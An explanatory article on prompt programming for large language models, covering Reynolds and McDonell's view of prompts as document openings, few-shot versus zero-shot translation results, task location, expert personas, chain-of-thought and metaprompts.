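# Prompt programming: Reynolds and McDonell on prompts as openings that a language model continues

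## GPT-3, prompts and the idea of predicting a writer

Prompt programming is the practice of getting a language model to do a task by choosing the text that it continues. The term was already in use in 2020, when people outside OpenAI began to experiment with the company's model GPT-3. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) proposed an early theory of the practice in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*. They argue that a prompt works like the opening of a document, and that a good prompt is one whose likely continuation does the task. Their theory starts from how such models are made.

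### How a language model continues text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any stretch of text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary (about 51,000 for GPT-3) a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it: P(first token) × P(second token | first) × P(third token | first two), and so on. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next in a large body of existing text. A model with no further training, such as the original GPT-3, is called a base model.

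To produce text, a program picks one token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the result. Picking the token is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are picked. The program in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1, the probabilities are unchanged. As T approaches zero, the program almost always picks the most likely token. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who published a long collection of GPT-3 experiments in 2020, advises a low temperature for questions with one right answer and a high one, perhaps 1, for fiction.

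The prompt is the text that a person supplies at the start. A base model receives a question, a command and half a recipe all as text to continue, because it has no separate channel for commands.

### Shots and meta-learning

OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, about four fifths from web pages and the rest from books and Wikipedia. The usual way to fit a model to a task had been fine-tuning, which means further training on thousands of solved examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) kept the weights unchanged and put the task into the prompt.

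Brown and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt describes the task without any solved examples, such as "Translate English to French:" followed by "cheese =>". A one-shot prompt adds one solved example. A few-shot prompt includes as many as fit into the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 can process at once, typically between 10 and 100. Scores usually improved with more examples. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The gap in scores between the three kinds of prompt often widened as models grew, which Brown and colleagues took as a possible sign that larger models are better at what they called meta-learning.

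"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes meta-learning as an outer and an inner loop. The outer loop is training, during which the model develops a broad set of skills. In the inner loop, which the paper calls in-context learning, the model reads a prompt and uses those skills to adapt quickly to the task there, or to recognise it.

The words "or to recognise it" matter. In a footnote, Brown and colleagues say that their terms are meant to stay neutral on whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or spots a pattern from its training. When discussing the limitations of their work, they describe a spectrum from recognising a familiar task to learning a skill from scratch. They thought that unscrambling words and defining nonsense words were likely to be learned on the spot, while translation "clearly must be learned during pretraining". They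 are therefore more careful in the text than in the title. Reynolds and McDonell object to the reading they think the title invites, that GPT-3 learns tasks from a handful of examples while it runs. That reading has lasted. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, notes that practitioners often reserve the term "in-context learning" for cases where a model appears to pick up a new task from the prompt.

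### Prompt writing by trial and error

Most of the practical knowledge about prompts in 2020 was in blog posts and on social media, and Reynolds and McDonell present their work as a synthesis of it. Gwern had the largest collection. Gwern found that simply asking GPT-3 for the desired text sometimes worked. When it didn't, Gwern recommended imagining that a person had already written the text and asking how its first few sentences would sound. For example, a prompt for a plain summary of a difficult passage could open with a parent whose second grader has asked what the passage means.

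Gwern also insisted that a failed prompt is weak evidence about what a model can do. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on Word in Context, in which the model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. They tried several phrasings, and GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than chance. Gwern reports that better prompting raises the score above 70%. If so, GPT-3 had the ability and the original prompts failed to elicit it.

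Others worked on arithmetic and reasoning. Zachary Robertson used a dialogue to lead GPT-3 through a mathematical problem in steps. A Twitter user called KaryoKleptid did something similar in AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3 and so gave players indirect access to it. Gwern warned against treating the game as GPT-3 itself, because its developers had fine-tuned the model on adventure stories and its software altered prompts without showing players the changes.

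Gwern's theory was closer to the meta-learning view than Reynolds and McDonell's would be. In Gwern's view, the temporary numbers a network computes as it reads a prompt amount to a new model tailored to that text, and a longer prompt is more like training. Reynolds and McDonell adopted many of Gwern's prompting methods but explained them differently.

### From predicting text to predicting writers

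Their argument begins with the training target. At each position in the training text, the right answer is whatever token came next in the original. The model therefore approximates the process that put that token there, and the process was, for the most part, a person writing. What GPT-3 approximates, on this view, is human language as people have used it in books, articles, blogs and internet comments. (This describes a base model; post-training changes what a model approximates.)

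Reynolds and McDonell argue that predicting text well involves modelling human behaviour and the things people write about, as well as grammar. To predict how a conversation between two theoretical physicists continues, for example, a system needs some understanding of the physics and of what each speaker is trying to convey. They draw on Leo Gao's *Building AGI Using Language Models* (2020), which contrasts language with board games. A record of Go games concerns only the board, whereas natural language encodes information about the whole world.

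Strictly, that conclusion holds only for a perfect predictor. A real model can predict much of a text from shallow regularities, such as which words tend to appear together. Reynolds and McDonell grant that GPT-3 is far from perfect, and remark that the world would look very different if it were not. They consider it a good approximation because, in samples of its output, many of them Gwern's, it handles metaphor, cultural reference and the psychology of characters coherently. These samples do not show what happens inside the network, but advice on writing prompts requires only that the output vary with the prompt roughly as human writing would.

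To predict how a passage continues, a reader asks who wrote it and for what purpose. Writing a prompt reverses the problem, because the prompter starts from the continuation and asks what text would naturally lead to it. Both tasks require thinking about tone, implication and plausibility, and Reynolds and McDonell liken the work to persuasion. An instruction therefore has no special authority over a base model. "Translate French to English" works to the extent that, in human writing, a translation tends to follow such a line.

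Reynolds and McDonell doubt that anyone could write down an exact theory of how a prompt leads to its continuation, which they consider as hard as writing the equations for all of observable physics. People still have an advantage, because they have spent their lives learning how one piece of language leads to another.

Reynolds and McDonell call this an anthropomorphic approach to prompts and distinguish it from anthropomorphizing the model. The prompt writer imagines one or more "virtual" human writers who might have produced the text so far. Unlike a human writer, they say, the model can do little silent reasoning between tokens, and its output resembles many authors at once. They also write of GPT-3 producing "simulations" of well-known figures, but they never call the model a simulator. The pseudonymous writer janus introduced that name in a 2022 theory.

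### Ruling out the wrong continuations

The resemblance to many authors leads them to correct the simplest form of their own advice. It is tempting to ask how a person would continue a given prompt, as though there were one person with one purpose. The model's probabilities, they point out, cover the ways in which *any* person might continue it. Reynolds and McDonell give no formula, but one can write the idea as a mixture:

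P(continuation | prompt) = Σ P(writer | prompt) × P(continuation | prompt, writer)

The sum covers every kind of writer or document that could have begun with the prompt. As a made-up example, if 60% of the weight falls on documents in which a translation comes next and 40% on French texts that continue in French, about 40% of samples will be in French, however well the model can translate. So a prompt has to fit the wanted continuation and also make the unwanted ones implausible.

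Their worked example is a translation prompt that starts with the instruction "Translate French to English:" and, on the same line, a French sentence that opens "Mon corps est un transformateur de soi". The most common failure is that the model adds another French sentence. A writer could reasonably do the same, since the instruction could introduce a passage of any length and nothing shows that the passage is over.

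A line break after the French sentence makes English more likely to come next, but passages often run over several lines. Changing the instruction to "Translate this French sentence to English" also helps, because it specifies a single sentence. Quotation marks show where that sentence begins and ends, but the quoted words could still be dialogue in a longer French text that continues after the closing mark.

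Reynolds and McDonell's remedy is a layout in which a translation is the only sensible continuation. One line gives the sentence after the label "French:", and the next contains only the label "English:". Almost any document laid out this way would continue with the English version. Their second version, in prose, gives the French phrase followed by "the masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English". Both prompts specify the task, but the words "masterful" and "flawlessly" also indicate how well the imagined writer performs it. Gwern makes a similar point about errors in a prompt, which suggest a careless author and so lead GPT-3 to predict more careless text.

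Reynolds and McDonell ranked the intermediate steps based on their experience with GPT-3 and give no success rate for each, but they did measure translation quality for the two final prompts. They also looked at how OpenAI's zero-shot prompt failed, and found that GPT-3 often made no attempt to translate. Instead, it wrote another French sentence or printed blanks and underscores, as if for a student to fill in. The blanks suggest that GPT-3 was continuing the prompt as a language workbook, where a writer would ask for a translation and then leave a space for it.

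Gwern had run into the same problem with literary parodies. GPT-3 would start a parody and then drift into one-line reviews of famous novels, or into fan fiction with a preface. Writing the first two or three sentences of a sample parody fixed this.

Examples in a prompt can also narrow the range of likely continuations. Reynolds and McDonell suggest that after many instances of one pattern, anything but another instance becomes unlikely, whereas a single example leaves more continuations plausible. This fits a result Brown and colleagues reported on LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. An ordinary language model cannot tell that exactly one word should follow, so it also assigns probability to longer continuations. GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples and 86.4% with a set of fill-in-the-blank examples. With only one such example it scored 72.5%, which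 Brown and colleagues thought was perhaps because models need several examples to recognise the pattern.

### How far the comparison with programming goes

Reynolds and McDonell describe prompt writing as "programming in natural language", and part of the comparison is exact. The same model does different jobs depending on the text it receives, with no change to its weights. The word "translate" acts much like a call to a function that someone else has written, because it starts the task without explaining how to do it. Gwern would even do a kind of debugging, checking the probability of each token in an output to find where it went wrong.

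Unlike statements in a programming language, prompts have no specification that fixes what they do. Their effect depends on the text a particular model was trained on, and Gwern notes that prompts do not transfer from one model to another. A compiler rejects a malformed program, but a base model will continue any text, so a prompt that doesn't work as intended still produces fluent text and no error message.

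Reynolds and McDonell call natural language "indeterministic", a word that covers both the randomness of sampling and ambiguity. A temperature near zero largely removes the randomness but not the ambiguity. If the most likely continuation of the bare translation prompt is another French sentence, a model at temperature zero will produce that sentence every time.

Reynolds and McDonell nevertheless expected that anyone fluent in a natural language could become a programmer. They saw labour as the main obstacle, because a prompt made for one kind of task usually works better than a general one but takes a person considerable time to design. They therefore proposed metaprompts, which hand part of that work to the model.

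## Do examples teach a task or identify it?

If a prompt works like the opening of a document, solved examples are part of that opening and show what kind of document it is. Reynolds and McDonell call this task location, meaning that the examples indicate which of the tasks the model learned in training is wanted now. On the meta-learning account, the examples teach the task instead. A few English-French sentence pairs cannot teach anyone French vocabulary and grammar, so a model that translates well after reading them must have known both languages already.

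In late May 2020, just after OpenAI released its paper and before Reynolds and McDonell wrote theirs, nostalgebraist's *GPT-3* (2020) raised a similar doubt about arithmetic. OpenAI's arithmetic prompts contained 50 solved problems. A model that can already add might need an example or two to "locate the task", in nostalgebraist's phrase, but it is hard to see what a fiftieth would add. To learn addition from the prompt, a model would need a general ability to pick up formal systems from examples. nostalgebraist thought such an ability would be remarkable in a language model, and doubted that OpenAI's researchers meant to claim it.

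### The translation experiment

Reynolds and McDonell asked whether examples are necessary. Budget and time limited them to one task, French-to-English translation, with test sentences from a 2014 translation workshop (WMT'14). They ran two GPT-3 models, Babbage and Curie, through OpenAI's API. OpenAI had not published the models' sizes, so they inferred that the two matched the versions with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters in the GPT-3 paper.

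They scored the output with BLEU, which measures how closely a machine translation matches a human one:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the output that also occur in the human translation, p₂ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on up to four words. BP, the penalty for short output, is 1 if the output is at least as long as the human translation and less than 1 otherwise. Scores usually appear multiplied by 100. A French sentence scores close to zero when the translation should be in English, but a good English translation also loses points if its wording differs from the human one.

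| Prompt | Babbage / 6.7B | Curie / 13B |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's published score, no examples | 15.5 | 22.4 |
| OpenAI's published score, 1 example | 31.6 | 31.4 |
| OpenAI's published score, 64 examples | 36.4 | 38.3 |
| OpenAI's format rerun, no examples | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format rerun, 1 example | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's format rerun, 10 examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Colon format, no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 |
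| Colon format, 1 example | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Colon format, 10 examples | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| "Masterful French translator", no examples | 26.5 | 32.9 |

The colon format uses the labels "French:" and "English:". Reynolds and McDonell used ten examples because API limits ruled out a rerun with 64.

The results for Curie are the best evidence for task location. Without any examples, switching from OpenAI's format to the colon format raised the score by 14.6 points. Adding ten examples in OpenAI's format raised it by only 9.2 points, and adding ten in the colon format raised it by just 0.1. We would expect this if examples only make the task clear and the colon format had already done so.

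On Babbage, the colon prompt scored 23.5, slightly below the ten-example rerun's 25.1. The translator prompt scored higher than the rerun on both models, though by only 1.4 points on Babbage.

According to the paper's abstract, zero-shot prompts "can significantly outperform few-shot prompts". The table supports this for ten-example prompts on Curie, but none of the new prompts reached OpenAI's published scores with 64 examples. Those scores are not directly comparable, because the rerun of OpenAI's one-example prompt also scored below the published figure, by 7.3 points on Curie and 9.8 on Babbage. Reynolds and McDonell suggest that OpenAI had changed its API or had used settings it did not report. The two models may also have been smaller than they assumed. The table cannot show whether 64 examples would have improved the colon prompt.

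With ten examples, Curie scored 33.4 in the colon format and 27.9 in OpenAI's. The simplest version of task location does not easily explain this gap, because if ten translations are enough to identify the task, the two formats should do about equally well. Either some doubt about the task remained after ten examples in OpenAI's format, or the format also affects how well the model translates.

The table has no error bars, and it covers only one wording of each format. EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, measured how much accuracy varied across a range of few-shot prompts on SST, a sentiment classification task. Babbage averaged 69.4% with a standard deviation of about 8 points, and Curie averaged 67.4% with a similar spread. These figures are a reason not to conclude much from a gap of one or two points in the translation scores, though they do not give a margin of error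 for those scores, because accuracy and BLEU are different scales. The order of the examples can also change a score, and an order that works well for one model may not work well for another.

Reynolds and McDonell say they saw the same pattern with most of OpenAI's worst zero-shot prompts, especially those for question answering, but they give no figures. In OpenAI's own tests of translation from Romanian to English, the full GPT-3 scored 19.9 with no examples, 38.6 with one and 39.5 with 64. One sentence pair is too little to teach Romanian, so nearly all of that gain must come from knowledge the model already had. From English to Romanian, it scored 14.1, 20.6 and 21.0, so even with 64 examples it remained more than ten points below earlier systems that also learned without paired translations. OpenAI suspected that writing Romanian was harder for GPT-3 because its tokens came from mostly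 English text.

### When an example misleads

Adding a single example lowered the colon prompt's score by 5.7 points on Curie and 5.5 on Babbage. When Reynolds and McDonell read the output, they found that GPT-3 had treated the example's meaning as relevant to the new sentence, as if both belonged to one continuous story. They call this semantic contamination. A person who sees a translated sentence followed by another French sentence might also assume that they come from the same text. Using several unrelated examples, or presenting the examples as independent, makes that reading less plausible. Contamination can also be useful, because a prompter can choose examples whose content bears on the question.

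In OpenAI's format, by contrast, one example helped a great deal, probably because the zero-shot prompt left the task so unclear that the example did more good than harm. The colon prompt left little ambiguity for an example to remove.

This suggests a sharper test. Reynolds and McDonell call it a catastrophic failure when the model does not attempt a translation, as often happened with OpenAI's zero-shot prompt. An average cannot distinguish a model that always translates badly from one that translates well half the time and otherwise writes more French. Very roughly:

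average score ≈ share of sentences attempted × average quality of the attempts

(This is only an approximation, because BLEU pools its counts over the whole test set.) If Curie's attempts with OpenAI's prompt were as good as its output with the colon prompt, its score of 18.7 would mean it attempted about 56% of the sentences. Reynolds and McDonell predicted that without the catastrophic failures, scores for zero and 64 examples would be similar or even equal, while scores for one example would be significantly worse because of contamination. They did not test this in the paper, but they recommended that benchmarks report results both with and without such failures.

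janus took up the question in a follow-up, *Language models are 0-shot interpreters*. According to nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, janus's experiment seemed to confirm that zero-shot prompts were less reliable than few-shot prompts at getting the model to attempt the task, but that its attempts were about as accurate. (nost is a shorter name for nostalgebraist.) janus also used a control prompt with no information about the task. In larger models, more of the total improvement came from going from the control to the zero-shot prompt, and less from adding examples.

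That result bears on OpenAI's observation that larger models gain more from examples, which had encouraged talk of meta-learning. Larger models also gain more from an instruction without examples. nost argues that a few-shot score can rise because the model is better at guessing what the prompt writer wants as well as better at doing it, and that people tend to credit the whole rise to better performance of the task itself. On most of OpenAI's benchmarks, GPT-3 with examples did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller. Either GPT-3 had abilities that the prompts did not bring out, or the extra size had improved it very little.

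### Task location as Bayesian inference

Researchers have since analysed in-context learning as Bayesian inference, which makes the idea of locating a task more exact. Suppose that the instruction and layout give each possible task some initial probability. Every example then multiplies the weight of a task by the probability of seeing that example if the task were the right one:

P(task | examples) ∝ P(task) × P(example 1 | task) × P(example 2 | task) × …

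To answer a new question, the model averages over the tasks that remain plausible:

P(answer | question, examples) = Σ P(task | examples) × P(answer | question, task)

This is the previous section's mixture over writers, with tasks in place of writers. In the same made-up case, the document has a 60% chance of being a translation and a 40% chance of continuing with more French. If an example is nine times as likely in the first kind of document as in the second, one example raises the probability of translation to 93% and two raise it to 99%. Further examples change it very little. If the layout alone puts the probability near 100%, examples add almost nothing, as in Curie's scores with the colon prompt.

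In the formula, examples can only raise the weight of tasks that the model can represent. If those are whole tasks from its training, such as translation, the examples select one. But a model might also be able to combine familiar operations into tasks that were not in its training. Finding the right combination from examples would still be selection in the formula, though most people would call it learning.

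### Damaged examples

Researchers have also tested what a model takes from examples by corrupting them. On classification tasks, Min and colleagues (2022) found that correct labels mattered little, and that examples with random labels still did better than no examples. Yoo and colleagues (2022) found that reversing the labels does matter. The Bayesian account can accommodate both findings. Randomly labelled examples still show the format, the kind of text and the available answers, while consistently reversed labels are good evidence that the prompter wants them reversed.

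Raunak, Awadalla and Menezes (2023) ran the same kind of test on translation in *Dissecting In-Context Learning of Translations in GPTs*. They mainly used OpenAI's text-davinci-002 to translate between English and German and between English and Russian, with up to eight good examples in the prompt. They then scrambled the word order of the source sentences, scrambled or reversed the word order of the translations, or paired sentences with the wrong translations. They scored the results with COMET-QE, a trained model that rates a translation without comparing it to a human one.

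Scrambling the source sentences had little or no effect. Scrambling the translations did serious damage, and more examples made it worse. The later model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct scored 34.2 on English to German with intact examples, 35.2 with scrambled sources and 25.5 with scrambled translations. Wrong pairings also hurt when the prompt had several examples. (With only one, there is nothing to swap.)

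These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the model learns to translate from the pairs, since scrambling the English destroys much of the information it would need. They also rule out a version of task location in which examples only identify the task. Eight scrambled German sentences still make it obvious that German is wanted, yet the results were much worse than with no examples. The model seems to treat the examples as a sample of the output to produce. That fits the view of a prompt as the opening of a document, because a document that opens with eight garbled translations will probably continue with another.

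Raunak and colleagues then supplied the missing information without solved examples. In their method, Zero-Shot-Context, the model first generates text in the target language and then translates with that text in its prompt. On English to German, the COMET-QE score rose from 32.3 to 37.7, compared with 39.9 with one real example. On English to Russian, it rose from 35.4 to 40.7, higher than with one, two or four examples. A single random sentence in the target language also helped, though less. The gains largely disappear under BLEU, which rose by half a point for German and fell by a point for Russian. Raunak and colleagues trust COMET-QE more, citing research on BLEU's weaknesses. The models also had some training in following instructions, so the results may not carry over exactly to the original GPT-3.

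Part of the benefit came from fewer answers in the wrong language, a kind of failure Reynolds and McDonell had also seen. Bawden and Yvon (2023), in *Investigating the Translation Performance of a Large Multilingual Language Model*, found the same problem in BLOOM, another large model, when it translated without examples. Few-shot prompts brought its results much closer to the state of the art. Examples from one pair of languages could also help with another pair. Such examples can show that the task is translation and how to lay out the answer, but they contain little of the vocabulary the new pair requires.

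### Tasks the model may not know

Translation is a favourable case for task location, but OpenAI designed its word puzzles to be unlike anything in the training data. In one, GPT-3 had to remove random punctuation marks and spaces from between the letters of a word. It solved 8% with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with 100. When it had to restore a word whose letters had been rotated, it solved 4%, 22% and 38% with the same numbers of examples. OpenAI's researchers therefore thought that GPT-3 learned such puzzles from the examples in the prompt.

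The low scores without examples could partly reflect unclear instructions. Unclear instructions are a weaker explanation for the gain between one example and 100, because a person would understand the punctuation puzzle after two or three. Reversing a word is just as easy to understand, yet GPT-3 stayed below 1% on it however many examples the prompt contained. Its tokens usually cover several letters, which makes spelling hard for it. So examples greatly improved some unfamiliar skills but did not help with word reversal.

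A prompt can supply new information. OpenAI's researchers invented the verb "farduddle", defined it as jumping up and down very fast, and asked GPT-3 to use it in a sentence. nostalgebraist found this more interesting than most of the benchmark results and was puzzled that the researchers reported only six trials, all successful. GPT-3 could not have learned the meaning of "farduddle" in training, but it had already learned how verbs work and how to use a definition.

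A co-author of *Prompt Programming* later objected to readers who took the paper to mean that zero-shot prompts are always better. The co-author wrote that examples are often the best way to communicate a task, particularly one with an unusual format, and illustrated this with Roish, an invented language in which every word gains the ending "ro". One translated sentence conveys this rule, which no existing name would convey. The paper also recommends examples for such cases, so the objection is more to how people read it than to what it argued.

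The effect of examples can depend on the model, as tests of list sorting show. Tests on janus's website had suggested that examples were a poor way to get GPT-3 to sort numbers and that a prompt written as Python code worked better. A researcher later repeated the comparison on davinci-002, a newer OpenAI model, using 200 trials for each prompt. With lists of ten numbers, the model sorted about 60% correctly without examples and only about 25% with 32 examples. Examples had hurt again, but the Python prompt, also at about 60%, did no better than a plain one. On five-number lists, davinci-002 did very well with every prompt. Mixtral 8x7B, an open base model, showed no clear difference between the prompts at any list length. The researcher tentatively suggested that models beyond a certain size may recognise a task like sorting however it is presented.

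## Ways to write a prompt, from naming the task to metaprompts

Reynolds and McDonell describe three ways to tell a model which task to do. A prompter can name or imply the task, show solved examples of it, or refer to a well-known person or scene that stands for it.

### Naming, showing and borrowing

A signifier is a pattern in a prompt that gets the model to perform a behaviour without explaining how. It can be a single word, such as "translate", or a longer description, such as a request to rephrase a paragraph for a second grader with an emphasis on real-world applications. The colon format is also a signifier, although it never mentions translation. Signifiers work only if the model has already learned the behaviour, but they are very compact. "Translate French to English" covers every possible French sentence, while a list of examples covers only a few, and the model has to infer the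 rest.

A demonstration consists of solved examples. Reynolds and McDonell think GPT-3 responds well to them because people often write texts that repeat one operation on different inputs.

A memetic proxy is a well-known character or situation that stands for a complex set of wishes. "Memetic" comes from "meme" in its older sense, an idea that spreads through a culture. Someone who wants a particular kind of moral advice could list criteria for a good answer, or write a prompt that asks Mahatma Gandhi or Ayn Rand. Either name brings in opinions and assumptions that would take paragraphs to spell out.

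A prompt can also use a scene to convey how the model should respond. Suppose the prompter wants GPT-3 to be thorough, explain things simply and point out mistakes. Reynolds and McDonell warn that a direct instruction could just as well start a comic dialogue in which an increasingly exasperated speaker finds fault with everything. A conversation between a teacher and a student implies the wanted qualities and makes the comedy less likely.

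Proxies and signifiers work by the same mechanism, and sometimes only the prompter's purpose separates them. When a prompt asks for a passage in the style of Tolkien, his name is a signifier if the prompter wants his style in particular, and a proxy if they want high fantasy of any kind.

The paper tests only one prompt that resembles a proxy, the "masterful French translator", which did better than the plain colon prompt on Babbage but about the same on Curie.

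### Expert personas and accuracy

After ChatGPT's release in 2022, users began to open prompts with a role, such as "You are an expert economist". Researchers call this a persona, and several groups have tested whether it makes answers more accurate.

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested 162 roles on 2,410 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. Across nine models, no role improved accuracy significantly over a prompt without one, and some roles lowered it. Choosing the best role for each question in hindsight would have raised accuracy considerably, but with 162 attempts per question, some of that gain is bound to be luck. Their methods for picking a role in advance often did no better than picking one at random.

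*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found somewhat better results for personas on 27 tasks in knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. An expert persona helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. But irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, could lower accuracy by almost 30 percentage points. Reynolds and McDonell would not predict this drop from human writing, because a human reader would not expect someone's favourite colour to affect their ability in mathematics.

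*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports that a very short persona lowered accuracy on MMLU from 71.6% to 68.0%, and a long one lowered it to 66.3%. Results were mixed on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions whose answers another model grades out of ten. Long expert personas improved scores in writing, role-play, reasoning, science and information extraction, the last by 0.65 points, but lowered them by 0.65 points in coding and 0.20 in humanities. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona strengthens habits from post-training, such as tone, format and refusal, and interferes with the recall of facts from the original training. Consistent with this, a "safety monitor" persona raised the refusal rate on JailbreakBench, a safety test, from 53.2% to 70.9%. The higher reasoning score is harder to explain this way, and they attribute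 it to better-structured answers.

The effect of a role is clearer on open-ended questions. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 such questions and another model grade the answers out of five. With a well-matched expert role, the score for depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.92, while clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55. The average over all six criteria barely changed (4.39 and 4.38). Roles helped slightly when users wanted advice, especially in medicine and psychology, but hurt when they wanted a concept explained.

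These results are compatible with much of the original idea, because Reynolds and McDonell recommended proxies mainly for complex, open-ended tasks, and a role does change the manner of an answer. The results don't support using an expert role to get more facts right. All four studies used models with post-training, which already answer as a competent assistant. A base model might continue a question as anyone, including someone who doesn't know the answer, so an expert role could make more difference there. The studies also used generic roles and didn't test a named figure like Gandhi or a staged lesson.

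### Reasoning before the answer

Even when a prompt has GPT-3 answer as a well-chosen expert, the model can do little if it must answer at once. GPT-3 produces each token in a single pass through its network, which is a fixed amount of computation. When a multiple-choice prompt ends with "Answer:", the model must give its answer in the next token, so it has to solve the whole problem in one pass. A person taking the same test would use scratch paper. If the model writes out intermediate steps, it gets another pass for every token, and each pass can use what the earlier ones produced. Reynolds and McDonell suspected that the lack of scratch space partly explained why GPT-3 scored barely above chance on some sections of MMLU, although its free writing suggested wide knowledge.

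The reasoning also has to come before the verdict. Reynolds and McDonell argue that once a verdict is in the text, further computation only rationalises it. A document that opens with an answer usually goes on to defend it.

In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give an example chosen to show the difference between two models. Someone has 10 litres of orange drink that is two-thirds water, spills one litre, and adds the rest to 15 litres of pineapple drink that is three-fifths water. The mixture contains 6 + 9 = 15 litres of water. Llama-3.1-8B began its reply with 16, correctly worked out 15 a few sentences later, and then kept going until it returned to 16. Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics, did the working first and answered 15.

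To delay the verdict, Reynolds and McDonell use phrases such as "Let's consider each of these answer choices". This creates a practical problem for anyone scoring thousands of answers by program, because the reasoning can be of any length and may never end in a clear verdict. Their solution is to insert the words "Thus, the correct answer is" and read off what the model writes next. To decide when, they calculate after every token how likely the model would be to write that phrase at that point:

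P(phrase | text so far) = P(first token of phrase | text so far) × P(second token | text so far, first token) × …

A conclusion is unlikely to come next in the middle of a calculation, but it becomes more likely as the reasoning nears its end. Reynolds and McDonell insert the concluding phrase where its probability peaks. A program can detect the peak only after the probability starts to fall, so it has to generate some extra text and then go back. They do not report how often this method picks the right moment.

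### Metaprompts

Someone still has to write a prompt for each task that elicits the right kind of reasoning, and Reynolds and McDonell intended metaprompts to save that work. A metaprompt is a general prompt fragment that, combined with a particular question, leads the model to write a specific prompt or procedure for answering it.

The shortest metaprompts are phrases. If "This problem asks us to" follows a question, the model is likely to continue by restating the goal, and that restatement then guides the rest of the answer. A longer metaprompt can be a template in which fixed text alternates with gaps for the model to fill. One template for multiple-choice questions starts a sentence introducing an analysis of each option, leaves a gap for the model to finish it, and then adds "Let's begin." Short gaps give the model less room to stray from the task.

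The most elaborate template, the "Expert Generator", has the model supply its own memetic proxy. A narrator types a question into a machine that simulates the person best qualified to answer it. GPT-3 fills in the kind of expert needed and then a name, and the narrator puts the question to that person. When the question was how humankind should ensure that artificial general intelligence is aligned, GPT-3 generated a description of someone who had thought a lot about the problem, then the name Elon Musk. It also wrote that the narrator was surprised the machine had not picked a philosopher or a computer scientist.

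GPT-3 got the paper's mathematics example wrong. The problem defines f(x) = x*x and asks for f(f(3)), which is f(9) = 81. The metaprompt was "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." GPT-3 wrote that f(f(3)) = f(3*3) = 3*3*3 = 27, multiplying 9 by 3 instead of squaring it. On the next line it correctly found that f(3) = 9, then repeated 27. This looks like the failure Reynolds and McDonell warn about, in which the model settles on an answer too early and keeps it despite later working that should have changed it. They printed the example without noting the error.

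A companion web page later marked the answer as wrong, and its writer admitted having taken similar reasoning for correct at first. The page covers seven trials with a known answer, of which two succeeded:

| Metaprompt | f(f(3)) | Word analogy | "Why is the sky blue?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "To solve this problem," | wrong | right | – |
| "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." | wrong | wrong | – |
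| Template: analyse each option | – | wrong | – |
| Expert Generator | wrong | – | right |

The analogy question asks for a pair related like "braggart" and "modesty". The answer is "fledgling" and "experience", because a fledgling lacks experience as a braggart lacks modesty. Given the "splitting it into steps" prompt, GPT-3 wrote a sensible four-step procedure. In applying it, GPT-3 wrote that one pair after another consisted of nouns, then chose "invalid" and "malady". GPT-3 succeeded only once, when the right answer was listed first, and the page's writer doubted that it would have succeeded with the answer in another position.

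For f(f(3)), the Expert Generator produced John von Neumann as the expert, but he only stared silently at the narrator, who kept repeating the question. That is a plausible continuation of a story. All of these trials are single outputs with no comparison, so they demonstrate the idea but don't measure it.

### "Let's think step by step"

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, measured how adding "Let's think step by step" after each question affected accuracy on two sets of school mathematics problems. On MultiArith, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 answered 17.7% of the questions correctly without the phrase and 78.7% with it. On GSM8K, which is harder, the phrase raised its accuracy from 10.4% to 40.7%. The largest version of the original GPT-3, a base model, also improved greatly, but small models did not benefit. To retrieve the answer, they let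 the model finish its reasoning and then added "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which is much simpler than tracking a probability.

They also compared wordings on MultiArith. "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", the phrase that had produced 27, scored 72.2%, about four times the accuracy without any added phrase, so the one failed demonstration was a poor guide to its value. "Let's think" scored 57.5%, "Don't think. Just feel." 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5%. The phrase therefore has to encourage reasoning, and the exact words make a large difference even among phrases that do.

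Worked examples did better still. Wei and colleagues had shown earlier in 2022 that prompts work better when their examples include the reasoning, a method they named chain-of-thought prompting. With eight such examples, text-davinci-002 reached 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K. With eight examples that gave only the answers, it reached 33.8% and 15.6%, so most of the improvement comes from the reasoning. The content of the examples also matters, since worked examples from a test of common sense raised the MultiArith score only to 27.0%.

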